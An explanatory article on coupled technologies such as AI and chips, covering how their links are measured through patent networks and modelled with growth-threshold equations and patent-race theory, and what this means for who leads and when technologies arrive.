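# Races over several linked technologies: who leads, and how timelines are forecast

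## What are coupled technologies, and what is a race over them?

Engineers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to design the computer chips that AI runs on. Better chips make AI models cheaper to train and run, and better models help engineers improve the next chip. AI and chips are coupled technologies, meaning that progress in one changes the speed of progress in the other. Firms and governments compete over many such technologies at once, including AI, semiconductors, energy, robots and biotechnology. The links between them affect who is likely to lead and how well anyone can forecast when a given technology will arrive.

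Of the two links, the one from chips to AI is older. Training a model takes an enormous number of calculations, which chips perform. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Crosscutting Themes and Commonalities* (2026), part of a yearly survey of ten fields, describes an earlier step, in which materials scientists look for new semiconductors. These may allow chips that use less energy, and such chips lower the cost of training.

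The link from AI to chips has grown quickly. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes a system that treats chip layout as a kind of game. AlphaChip starts from an empty grid, places one component at a time, and receives a reward based on the quality of the finished layout. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in its own AI chips, called TPUs. According to Google DeepMind (2026), by May 2026 a newer system, AlphaEvolve, had become a regular tool for designing the next TPUs, and one of its circuits had gone into the silicon. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, described this as TPUs helping to design their successors.

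OpenAI followed in November 2026 with *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, about work on its own AI chip, Jalapeño, and on processors from the chip company AMD. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported OpenAI's figures in *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026). Changes that the models proposed shrank Jalapeño's vector unit by about 13% and its matrix unit by about 10%. Parts of AMD's leading graphics processor improved by up to 14% on measures of power, performance and area, which OpenAI described as roughly a year of ordinary design progress in under five months. Several steps remain between improving parts of a chip and improving AI. AMD has only recently sent some of the new designs for manufacture, so it will be some time before anyone trains or runs a model on them.

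This chain of links forms a feedback loop because it returns to its start. AI has more than one such loop. Many couplings, however, run in only one direction, and they work in quite different ways.

### Four kinds of link

One technology can be a tool for research on another. For example, AI programs that predict protein structures help synthetic biologists, who design organisms and their parts. The programs save work when biologists are choosing what to build, but the organism itself doesn't need to contain any AI.

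One technology can also be a physical input to another. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review notes that cheaper semiconductors lowered the cost of DNA sequencing. Synthetic biology relies on sequencing, so a gain in chip-making helped a field two steps away.

Sometimes only ideas pass from one field to another. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on machines far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists AI methods that researchers took from the study of brains and behaviour. The artificial neuron came from work on the anatomy of nerves, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, came from behaviourist psychology.

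One technology may also provide demand and money for another. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) point to nineteenth-century America, where railways needed steel rails and both railways and steamships needed metal that could contain steam. Transport firms were willing to pay for better materials, which also benefited other users.

A single pair of technologies can have several of these links. Chips are a physical input to AI, AI is a tool for chip design, and AI companies' spending on chips is a source of demand. The links differ in how easily a rival can block them. A government can stop a shipment of chips at the border, but knowledge is harder to contain. The Stanford survey describes it spreading through open-source work, licensing, theft and reverse engineering. Nuclear weapons are the survey's exception, since would-be builders have mostly lacked fissile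 material rather than know-how.

### Coupling and "convergence"

Much recent writing on linked technologies uses the word "convergence", often to mean combining several technologies in one product or operation. The World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence Report* (2025), written with the consultancy Capgemini, describes three phases: "combination", the integration of distinct technologies; "convergence", the restructuring of value chains; and "compounding", the network effects and wider changes among firms. The Forum's *Technology Convergence Is Redefining Competitive Advantage* (2026) claims that advantage now comes more from combining technologies at scale than from owning the most advanced ones. That may well be sound advice for a company, but a company can combine existing technologies skilfully without making any of them improve faster.

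The electric car is a good test case. Batteries, lightweight materials, sensors and computing power all had to reach a certain standard before the modern electric car was practical. A better sensor does not, however, make battery chemistry advance more quickly. The difference matters for dates. If a product needs technologies A and B, it cannot arrive before the later of the two:

T(product) ≥ max(T(A), T(B))

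When a goal requires two technologies, A and B, that develop independently, the slower one is the bottleneck, and speeding up the faster one gains nothing. But if A and B are coupled, speeding up A can change when B arrives.

A combination of technologies can become a coupling through demand, so the boundary between the two is not sharp. For example, once car makers order batteries in very large numbers, their orders can pay for battery research. The preface to the World Economic Forum's 2025 report presents a similar idea, drawn from the technology theorist W. Brian Arthur, that each new combination becomes a building block for further inventions.

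### General-purpose technologies

A few technologies have links to a large part of the economy. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg gave the standard account of these "general-purpose technologies" in a 1995 paper in the *Journal of Econometrics*. They define a general-purpose technology as one that many sectors use as an input, that keeps improving, and that has "innovational complementarities" with its uses, meaning that advances in it make research in the sectors that use it more productive. Their examples are the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors. The electric motor gave factory owners cheaper power and also let them redesign the whole flow of work, because they no longer had to group machines around belts and shafts.

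Their model makes the mechanism exact. Take a firm that builds personal computers around a microprocessor bought from someone else. Let *z* be the quality of the processor, *w* its price, and *T* the level of the computer maker's own technology. The computer maker chooses *T* to maximise

π(*w*, *z*, *T*) − C(*T*)

where π is the gross return and C(*T*) the cost of the research needed to reach *T*. The complementarity is the assumption that

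∂²π / ∂*z* ∂*T* > 0

A further improvement to the computer earns more when the processor inside it is better, so the computer maker responds to a better processor by doing more research. Better computers likewise raise the demand for processors, and with it the return on improving *z*, so the processor maker does more research when computers improve.

Such a pair can settle at more than one level of investment. Both sides may invest heavily, or each may invest little because the other does. Even the best of these outcomes falls short of what would be best for the two sides together, if the processor maker's share of the gains does not grow with quality. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg think this assumption is plausible but do not prove it. The shortfall arises because a processor maker that charges only the cost of making one more processor earns nothing on its research, while a higher price takes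 away part of the reward for research on computers. There is also a loss between users. Hearing aid makers were the first to buy transistors, and radio makers followed soon after. Early purchases help pay for better transistors, but later users do not repay the early ones for this benefit, which economists call a spillover. The model cannot show how large spillovers are, so they have to be measured.

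They also find that all the sectors may advance more slowly if each side has trouble foreseeing the other's technology. In the extreme case, a computer maker with no idea how good future processors will be plans as if processors will never improve. So a forecast of when a coupled technology will arrive can affect the arrival date.

In this model, a single producer makes the general technology and the firms want one another to succeed, so there is no race.

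### Why the order of arrival matters

Bostrom had a different worry, about which of several dangerous technologies would arrive first. Chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* defines a "technology coupling" as two technologies having "a predictable timing relationship". Developing one tends strongly to lead to the other, either because the first is a necessary precursor or because the second is an application too obvious and tempting to pass up. This is narrower than the general sense of coupling. Cheap chips sped up DNA sequencing, for example, but sequencing was not the inevitable next step after chips.

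Bostrom's main example is whole brain emulation, which would mean scanning a particular human brain in fine detail and running the result as software. To get there, researchers would collect a lot of data on brain anatomy and build better models of the brain's circuits. Others could use this half-finished work to make neuromorphic AI, which borrows features of the brain without faithfully copying any one brain. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom judged that efforts at emulation "would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they succeeded. If emulation is the safest form of machine intelligence, neuromorphic AI the most dangerous, and AI built from scratch somewhere in between, then people who push for emulation because it is safest may get the most dangerous form first. In that case, they would have done better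 to back AI built from scratch.

Bostrom concedes that the strength of this coupling is debatable, and Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests a way around it. Much of the brain's processing happens at a scale smaller than the cell, so emulation probably needs probes that can record at that scale inside a living brain. Neuromorphic AI could work with less detail. Work on the probes would therefore help both, but Eth argues it would help emulation more. If so, the order of arrival depends on which upstream technology people choose to advance, and the coupling may not be entirely fixed.

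The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if they all arrive in the end. Bostrom imagines a device that speeds up everything by the same factor, which would change nothing except the dates. For the outcome to differ, some things must speed up relative to others. Bostrom's example is superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology, on the premise that superintelligence would reduce the dangers of nanotechnology but not the other way round. A world that gets superintelligence first has to survive the dangers of superintelligence, but one that gets nanotechnology first has to survive the dangers of nanotechnology as well, before superintelligence arrives.

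Differential technological development is the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. Couplings make the policy harder to carry out, because speeding up a desirable technology is of little use if the only way to reach it is to develop a harmful one first.

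The order in which technologies arrive can also change who is ahead. Suppose one project has emulations six months before its nearest rival, and that they run 100,000 times faster than a human brain. They will have had the equivalent of 50,000 years to work on AI before the rival catches up, so a modest lead in emulation becomes a vast lead in AI. Progress in hardware can have the opposite effect. If computing power becomes plentiful well before anyone knows how to write the software for advanced AI, small projects have a better chance when the software does come. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, includes this point in its summary of his argument. Nobody has built an emulation, and the 100,000 figure is only illustrative. Still, the two cases have opposite effects, which is a reason to doubt that links between technologies favour the leader as a general rule.

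### What makes it a race

Rivals working on the same technology are in a race when part of the reward depends on rank. Two countries that breed better wheat are not racing, because each keeps its own harvest whichever succeeds first. Rewards can depend on rank in two ways.

A race may offer a prize for being first or a prize for being ahead. A patent is a prize for being first, and Bostrom's extreme case is a project that gets so far in front that it can prevent anyone from following. A race of this sort has an end, and winning by a week may be worth as much as winning by ten years. A prize for being ahead, such as a military edge or the customers who want the fastest chip available, lasts only as long as the lead. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review describes competition between nations as moving toward this second kind ("Winning isn't winning anymore"), with advantages that seldom last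 long. It makes an exception for fields that demand great scale or capital, including the building of large language models. Coupling mixes the two kinds of prize, since being ahead in chips may allow a country to be first in something else.

A competitor's lead is how far ahead it is in performance, in time or in the quantity it can produce. These measures often agree when there is only one technology, but they may not when there are several, as a hypothetical example shows.

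| Technology | Measure | Country A | Country B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | Score on a common test | 100 | 90 | A |
| Advanced chips | Number made per year | 1 million | 4 million | B |
| Robots | Year it reached today's standard | 2026 | 2024 | B |

B leads in two of the three rows. A leads in AI by ten points, but that is only a six-month lead if B's models gain 20 points a year. No one can tell who is winning from the six figures alone, because the answer also depends on how the technologies are linked. If AI turns out to be a powerful tool for designing chips and robots, A's advantage could spread to the other two rows. If the supply of chips is what holds AI back, B's fourfold chip output may matter more than anything else in the table.

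Even a single row can include several leaders. The United States' share of world semiconductor production fell from 37% to 12% over three decades, according to the Stanford survey, while manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea grew. The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML can make these machines. But three American national laboratories made major advances in the underlying laser technology in the 1990s, and ASML licensed the technology from the US government. ASML's newest model costs close to $370 million and the company can build only a handful a year, so its output helps determine how fast advanced chipmakers everywhere can progress.

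## How strongly do technologies speed one another up, and when does the process accelerate?

A link between two technologies is easier to name than to measure. Most attempts to measure one use patents, because inventors file them in nearly every field and a patent usually lists the earlier patents it builds on. When a drug patent cites a patent on a chemical compound, some knowledge has probably passed from chemistry to medicine. Economists can use millions of these citations to map which fields draw on which, then check whether a burst of invention in one field tends to come before a burst in the fields that draw on it.

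### The evidence from patents

Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation network*, made such a map from 1.8 million American patents that inventors applied for between 1975 and 2004. The US patent office sorts patents into 36 subcategories and 484 finer classes. For each pair of fields, the three economists worked out how often patents in one cited patents in the other, and how many years later. They used only the years 1975–1994 for this. They then predicted how many patents each field would produce in each year from 1995 to 2004:

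predicted patents in field *j* in year *t* = Σ F(*j*, *k*, *n*) × P(*k*, *t* − *n*)

Here P(*k*, *t* − *n*) is the number of patents in field *k* from *n* years earlier, and F is the rate at which field *j* cited patents of that age from field *k*. The sum covers every other field and every delay from one to ten years. Fields cite themselves more than they cite any other field, but the main test leaves these citations out because a field's old patents can appear to cause its new ones when something else is responsible. For example, steadily rising government funding would increase a field's patents every year.

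In 1975–1984, the rate of patenting in coatings was similar to that in nuclear and X-ray technology. About a quarter of what nuclear and X-ray inventors took from other fields came from electrical measuring and testing, and coatings depended to a similar degree on miscellaneous chemistry. Over the next ten years, patenting grew much faster in miscellaneous chemistry than in electrical measuring and testing. After 1995, coatings grew twice as fast as nuclear and X-ray technology.

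The same pattern held across the whole network. A subcategory with 10% more predicted patents had about 8% more actual ones, and the predictions accounted for 55% of the variation in patenting. Some of this is because big fields stay big. When Acemoglu and colleagues looked only at changes within each field, and removed the ups and downs common to all fields, the predictions accounted for 14% of the variation. In a more cautious estimate using finer classes, 10% more upstream innovation went with about 3.5% more patents over the following decade, among classes with the same amount of earlier patenting. This falls to about 2% after controlling for each class's broad category, and to about 1% in a version that predicts growth in patenting instead of its level.

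Demand could also produce a correlation like this, if active downstream fields prompted invention in the fields that supply them. Because the citation network is lopsided, Acemoglu and colleagues could run the test in the opposite direction, and they found that the upstream fields mattered most. Nearly all of the effect came from the ten upstream classes that a class cited most, and the next ten made no clear difference. The links also change slowly, with a correlation above 0.9 between the networks of consecutive decades.

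The result holds when any single subcategory is removed, but not when all the computing and communications fields are. Both fields boomed from 1995 to 2004, so the links may be weaker at other times.

Links between technologies can be found from the wording of patents as well as from citations. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini, 2025) uses 6.5 million patent abstracts from 1976 to 2021 and counts two fields as close if their abstracts share many words that are rare elsewhere. For each of 128 fields, it measures how much the field's close neighbours were patenting and how central the field was in the whole network, including its indirect connections. In the long run, the two had about equally large effects on a field's own patenting. A burst of invention among the neighbours raised patenting in less than five years but the effect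 then faded, while a gain in centrality took more than five years to have an effect, which lasted longer.

Both effects appeared only in the most recent decades, and they were larger when measured with the text of patents than with citations. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues point out that links between fields have been getting stronger while the returns to research have been falling, so weaker spillovers cannot be the reason for the fall.

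### Loops in the patent network

None of this shows that the links form loops. Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2017), in *Technology networks*, looked for loops directly, using patents from about 500,000 firms in more than 3,000 regions worldwide. They drew an arrow from one field to another if regions strong in the first were also strong in the second a year later more often than chance would produce. They then looked for an autocatalytic set, a term from chemistry that here means a group of fields in which every field receives an arrow from another member, with at least one closed loop at the group's core.

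In the early 1980s the set contained about 10% of all patents, nearly all in chemistry and metallurgy. In the last decade of the data, which ends in 2011, it contained almost 80% of patents but only slightly more than half of the fields. Electrical fields had by then replaced chemistry as its most important members. Patenting per field rose inside the set and stayed roughly flat outside it.

Napolitano and colleagues use a very simple model to explain why a loop might make such a difference. If activity in field 1 adds steadily to activity in field 2, but field 2 adds nothing to field 1, then field 1 stays constant and field 2 grows in a straight line. If field 2 also adds to field 1, each increase makes the next one larger and both grow exponentially. The regional data fit this explanation, but a region that attracts a lot of engineers may take up several fields in turn without any of them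 causing the others. Also, exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage each year, so a loop may be needed for the growth rate to keep rising, but it isn't enough by itself.

A count of patents also treats minor improvements and major inventions alike. *Modeling Innovation Ecosystem Dynamics through Interacting Reinforced Bernoulli Processes*, by Aletti, Crimaldi and colleagues, counts as successes only patents that many later patents cited. In American data from 1980 to 2018, past successes in one broad category raised the chance of success in others, with an estimated interaction strength of 0.643, which the paper describes as positive but short of the maximum. Despite these links, the number of successes grew more slowly than the number of patents, so a smaller share of patents became influential.

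### What patents miss

Citations have well-known faults. Inventors cite more than they used to, and citation habits differ between fields. Some applicants cite strategically, for example to block competitors in electronics, and the outcome of an application can depend on who examines it. Comparing the wording of abstracts avoids several of these problems, but it can't be used to tell which field helped the other.

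A more serious gap is that patents mainly record the movement of ideas, while much knowledge reaches a firm inside the equipment and components it buys. An AI company that trains a model on faster chips benefits greatly from the chip industry without citing any chip patents. These maps therefore largely omit physical inputs and demand, two of the most important kinds of link between AI and chips. They also miss trade secrets and most open-source software, both of which are important in AI.

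It is also unclear whether the maps apply to breakthroughs, because Acemoglu and colleagues describe their subject as normal science and leave open whether large leaps spread in the same way. Patents also do not measure performance, so 3.5% more patents does not mean that chips or batteries will improve 3.5% faster. The patent studies are good evidence that links exist, take years to act and mostly connect closely related technologies. Writing the links as equations for performance helps show when growth accelerates.

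### The threshold

Let *A* and *B* be the levels of two coupled technologies. Their growth rates are

*g*A = *a* · *B*^β · *A*^(−α)

*g*B = *b* · *A*^γ · *B*^(−δ)

The constants *a* and *b* set the starting pace. A 1% improvement in *B* raises *A*'s growth rate by about β%, so β measures how much *B* speeds up *A*. A 1% improvement in *A* lowers its own growth rate by about α%, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make. Similarly, γ measures how much *A* speeds up *B*, and δ measures how fast research on *B* gets harder. All four exponents are positive, and the money and labour devoted to research stay constant.

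To see whether growth is speeding up, take the logarithm of each equation and differentiate it with respect to time:

d(ln *g*A)/d*t* = β·*g*B − α·*g*A

d(ln *g*B)/d*t* = γ·*g*A − δ·*g*B

*A*'s growth rate rises only while *g*B/*g*A is greater than α/β. *B*'s growth rate rises only while *g*B/*g*A is less than γ/δ. Both can rise together only if there is some room between these two limits, which means

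α/β < γ/δ, or **βγ > αδ**

The ratio *g*B/*g*A approaches (α + γ)/(β + δ) over time. When the condition holds, this value lies between the two limits, so both technologies eventually accelerate, even if one slows at first.

To see what the condition means, suppose *A* gets 1% better. *B*'s growth rate rises and stays above its old value until *B* has improved by γ/δ per cent. That improvement lets *A* advance by (γ/δ) × (β/α) per cent before its own growth rate drops back. If the result is more than 1%, each trip round the loop produces a larger improvement than the one that started it, and if it is less than 1%, the effect dies away.

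Because the two links multiply, a strong one cannot make up for a missing one. If *A* does nothing for *B*, γ is zero and so is the product, however much *B* helps *A*. The link from chips to DNA sequencing, for example, could not have made progress in both fields accelerate without limit on its own, because sequencing would also have had to improve chips. Two links of very different strengths can still pass the threshold. If α and δ are both 0.5, the threshold is their product, 0.25, so with β = 1, a γ of 0.3 is enough but 0.2 is not.

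Real technologies belong to larger networks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a general condition that covers any number of linked research sectors and includes a loop through the economy, in which higher output pays for more research. The two equations above are a small special case. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such models, explains that the strength of a loop is the product of the strengths of its links, and that the strengths of separate loops add up. So a loop through chip design and a loop through company revenue might each be too weak to sustain acceleration but strong enough together.

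### A symmetric example

Suppose that the two technologies are alike. Both start at a level of 1, *a* and *b* are 0.3 a year, and α and δ are 0.5. The levels of *A* and *B* then stay equal, and at a common level *x* both grow at a rate of 0.3 · *x*^(β − 0.5). Only the strength of the links varies in the table. Growth rates are continuously compounded, so a constant rate of 30% a year means a gain of about 35% after one year.

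| β = γ | βγ (αδ = 0.25) | Level after 5 years | Level after 10 years | Years to a thousandfold gain | Growth rate at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 4.0 | 14 | 33 | 15% a year |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 20 | 23 | 30% a year |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 5.1 | 35 | 17 | 60% a year |

At 0.5, the help from the other technology exactly cancels the growing difficulty of research. Growth stays at 30% a year, and a thousandfold gain takes ln(1000)/0.3, or about 23 years. At 0.4 the links still help a great deal, but growth gradually slows. At 0.6 growth keeps getting faster, and the level is

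*x* = (1 − 0.03*t*)^(−10)

which becomes infinite after 33 and a third years.

Changing the strength of the links by 0.1 shifts the date of a thousandfold gain by six to ten years. Yet after five years the three cases are still close, at 4.0, 4.5 and 5.1. With five years of slightly noisy data, it would be hard to tell whether a pair of technologies was above or below the threshold.

### Is AI above the threshold?

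For most pairs of technologies, nobody has good estimates of the four exponents, though there is some evidence on how fast research gets harder. According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors find that steady progress has required ever more research effort. These industries have therefore not been able to sustain acceleration on their own.

AI is a special case because it may increasingly supply the research effort itself. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of this loop, in which more efficient AI software gives more capable models, and more capable models help researchers to find better software. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The loop sustains acceleration if

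return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

The estimate of the return to research comes from comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research inputs. Both had roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency (one natural-log unit) corresponds to about 6.5 index points. Acceleration therefore requires each additional point to raise research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15%.

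The actual effect seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger.

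That conclusion depends heavily on inputs that nobody outside the companies can measure well. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that the efficiency of AI software improves tenfold each year, rather than threefold. If that estimate is used and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, and 9% would exceed it. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months, so research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. Given these uncertainties, the gap between 9% and 15% is too small to be much evidence against a sudden acceleration.

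### Bottlenecks

The accelerating case in the table cannot continue forever, because no technology becomes infinitely good. The equations give a level of 10 billion by year 30 and 10^20 by year 33. Some necessary part of the process would probably fail to keep up long before then.

A hypothetical chip needs 24 months of design, then 12 months of manufacturing and testing. AI speeds up only the design.

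- If design becomes 10 times faster, the whole project takes 14.4 months, so it is 2.5 times faster than before.
- If design becomes 100 times faster, the project takes just over 12 months and is about 2.9 times faster.
- If design takes no time at all, the project still takes 12 months, and it is only 3 times faster.

Cunningham and colleagues write this kind of limit as

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

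where *A* is the efficiency of the whole process and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of two necessary parts. However large *A*₂ becomes, *A* can never exceed *A*₁. The formula also has a consequence for the threshold. As *A*₂ grows, a further 1% improvement in it adds less and less to the whole, so the link from *A*₂ to the rest of the loop weakens. A pair of technologies can therefore start above the threshold and later fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", and expect AI to have such spurts because it will be better at improving some parts of AI research than others. A stalled loop can start again if AI learns to speed up the part that was holding it back.

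AI might also get rapidly better at the tasks needed to improve AI, such as writing and optimising code, while improving more slowly at everything else. Software suits automated research because it can be tested in seconds, whereas much of the work in other technologies is harder to check. The loop within AI could then accelerate while AI's links to robots or energy stayed fairly weak.

Economists disagree about how much bottlenecks matter. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the slow parts "weak links". Computers invert matrices very quickly, for example, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones argues that economic growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, support this view with historical evidence. In the American economy, the productivity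 of machines at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. Most of the gains from automation have come from moving tasks from people to machines that keep improving, so the tasks that remain with people increasingly hold back the economy as a whole.

Davidson and colleagues get a much faster result. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if further tasks are automated quickly enough. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks. If this happens one task at a time over several decades, each task will be a bottleneck for a while, whereas rapid automation would keep the bottlenecks short.

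### Time lags and physical limits

In the equations above, an improvement in one technology helps the other immediately. In practice there is a delay, such as the time between a new chip design and the first model trained on the chip. This delay can slow progress greatly. In the table's accelerating case, with β and γ at 0.6, a thousandfold gain takes 17 years. If each technology benefits only from the level the other had reached five years earlier, and both stood at 1 before the start, the same gain takes about 30 years. Growth drops from 30% a year to about 17% in the first five years, then recovers slowly, reaching only about 27% after three decades.

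A fixed lag also prevents growth from becoming infinite at any date, though growth can still keep accelerating. If the lag is five years, each technology's growth over any five-year period depends on levels the other has already reached, which are finite, so neither can grow without limit in that period. The same is true of any fixed lag, even a month. A lag that shrinks as technology improves is a weaker safeguard against infinite growth, and engineers would presumably use better AI to shorten delays.

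Adding researchers does not always shorten a lag. In the simplest account of the AI loop, set out in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same computers, and these researchers then find better algorithms. But if each experiment takes a month and its result determines what to try next, twelve experiments take a year even with ten thousand researchers. Running many experiments at once helps only if the work can be divided that way.

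Some quantities also have a natural maximum. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as efficient in its use of the chip. Other kinds of software efficiency have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still improve a lot, so the limit for AI as a whole is unknown.

Computing power is a more immediate constraint. AI researchers need it for experiments as well as for training, and some algorithmic improvements work well only at large scale. If the supply of computers stopped growing, better ideas might bring smaller and smaller gains. More computers require capital from investors or AI revenue, as well as electricity, land and permission to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancelled projects totalled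 $85 billion over three years.

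## Do links between technologies help the leader or the pursuers?

Most of the formal work on races concerns patents. Two firms spend money on research, and the first to make the discovery takes the prize while the other gets nothing. Even in this simple contest, a tiny lead decides the outcome in some economists' models, while in others the firm behind works harder than the leader. Much depends on whether the firm behind has any way to get ahead. A link between technologies may give it one, since a discovery in a neighbouring field can be worth more than years of steady work. But the link may equally give the leader a tool that nobody else has.

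### Races for a single prize

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) begins with the worst case for a pursuer. A firm's chance of making the discovery in a given month depends only on its experience, the total time it has spent on the research. Early research loses money because only an experienced firm has good enough odds to cover its costs. One firm on its own could expect a profit, but two firms that stayed in until the discovery would each expect a loss.

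Suppose firm 1 starts a day before firm 2. If both carry on, firm 1 will be the first with enough experience to expect a profit from staying to the end, whatever the other does. Firm 2 would still expect a loss at that point, so it would have to leave. Both firms can work this out in advance, so firm 2 leaves at the start, even though discovery is partly luck and it would have had an almost even chance of winning. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small amount.

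The argument fails once the pursuer can overtake the leader. Leapfrogging usually means taking the lead without going through every stage the old leader did, but Fudenberg and colleagues use it for any overtaking in accumulated progress. They describe two ways it can happen.

One way a pursuer can overtake the leader is when the research has stages. If a firm needs a preliminary invention before it can start on the final one, the less experienced firm may get lucky and make the preliminary invention first. That puts it ahead, perhaps so far that the old leader gives up. Depending on the costs and the odds, the firm that starts behind may quit at once, stay for a limited time, or stay until the other firm completes the first stage.

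The other is a delay in seeing what the rival is doing. In this version, a firm can take one step towards the finish each period, or pay more than twice as much to take two, and it learns of its rival's choice one period late. When two firms are level near the finish, both take two steps. A firm one step behind sometimes gives up and sometimes takes two steps, hoping the leader is taking only one. A firm two steps behind always gives up. A larger prize doesn't change that, but it makes a firm one step behind willing to keep trying when the finish is further off. As the delay approaches zero, any lead becomes decisive again.

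In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1987) let each firm set its own pace through two equally difficult stages. They found that the leader always works harder than the follower, so a lead tends to grow in this model. The leader's next success wins the prize, while the follower's only draws it level. A level race is worth less than half the prize to each firm, because each has an even chance of winning and more research to pay for. If the follower does catch up, both firms speed up. In simulations with many different costs, prizes and interest rates, the firm that fell behind never increased its effort.

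A follower can also respond by taking more risk. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, another two-stage model, the leader again invests more, but the follower is more likely to pick the riskier of two research paths that take the same effort on average. The risky path makes sense for a firm that would probably lose if both firms took the safer one.

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, gets the opposite result on effort. In Grossman and Shapiro's race, work within a stage leaves nothing behind. A firm that has tried for three years without success has the same chance next month as a firm that started yesterday. Doraszelski lets knowledge build up, so that

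rate of discovery = *a* × (current effort) + *b* × (stored knowledge)^ψ

A leader with a large stock of knowledge already has good odds of winning, so it can ease off. The follower can't, so it spends more than the leader. The exception is when ψ is greater than 1, meaning that each addition to knowledge is worth more than the last. The follower then spends less than the leader early on and more only later.

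Doraszelski gives the example of the race to sequence the human genome. Celera Genomics challenged the public Human Genome Project in 1998 as the underdog and had a draft by 2000, while the public project brought its own target forward from 2005 to 2003. Working harder doesn't guarantee that the follower wins, because the leader in this model still has the better chance at equal effort, and the follower's extra spending may only narrow the gap.

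The evidence on which pattern is more common is mixed. Doraszelski cites several studies of real industries in which firms that had fallen behind at least sometimes increased their research. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* reports a laboratory experiment in which players put in the most effort when level, less when ahead and the least when behind, much as Grossman and Shapiro would expect. Players who started behind were also less likely to win.

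### When one discovery speeds up the next

In the staged races above, every firm has to make the preliminary invention. But a link between technologies is often optional, so a firm can build the product with the methods it has or first look for something that would make the work faster. Kim and Poggi (2025) study this choice in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, with COVID-19 vaccines as their example. Some firms used viral vectors, an established method, while Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used messenger RNA, which needed more basic research but then allowed faster development.

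Two firms race for one prize. A firm using the old method finishes at rate λL, where a rate of 0.1 a year means an average wait of ten years. It can instead search for a new method, which it finds at rate μ and then uses to finish at the higher rate λH. Searching and then using the new method is, by assumption, faster on average, so a firm with no rival would always search.

A rival changes this, because it may finish first. Suppose the rival finishes at a constant rate *h*. The firm's chance of winning is

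with the old method: λL / (λL + *h*)

by searching first: μ / (μ + *h*) × λH / (λH + *h*)

These are equal when *h* is

λ* = μλH(1/λL − 1/μ − 1/λH)

So a firm does better to search for the new method if its rival is likely to finish at a slower rate than λ*, and to use the old method if the rival's rate is faster. When each firm can see whether the other has found the new method, and nobody can patent it, there are three cases.

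- If λ* is above λH, both firms search, and the one left behind keeps searching even after its rival has succeeded.
- If λ* is between λL and λH, both search until one succeeds. The other then switches to the old method.
- If λ* is below λL, even a rival with the old method is too great a threat, and neither firm searches at all.

If λL = 0.1 and λH = 0.25, the product takes ten years on average with the old method and four with the new one.

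| μ | Average time to find the new method | λ* | What the firms do | Chance that the first to find it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 0.5 | Both search, and the loser of the search continues | 67% |
| 0.25 | 4 years | 0.125 | Both search, and the loser of the search rushes with the old method | 71% |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 0.05 | Neither searches | – |

In the middle row, the firm left behind wins about 29% of the time if it rushes with the old method, since 0.1/(0.1 + 0.25) is 0.286. If it kept searching for the better method, it would have a 50% chance of finding it before its rival finished, and then a 50% chance of winning, so it would win 25% of the time. The firm is therefore right to give up on the better method.

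In the bottom row, competition stops both firms from developing the technology that would have helped most. The search route takes 9 years on average, one less than the old method. But a firm that searched while its rival used the old method would win only about 48% of the time, so neither firm searches. As rivals using the old method, they take 5 years on average. If they cooperated, they would search together, share what they found and finish after 4.5 years on average.

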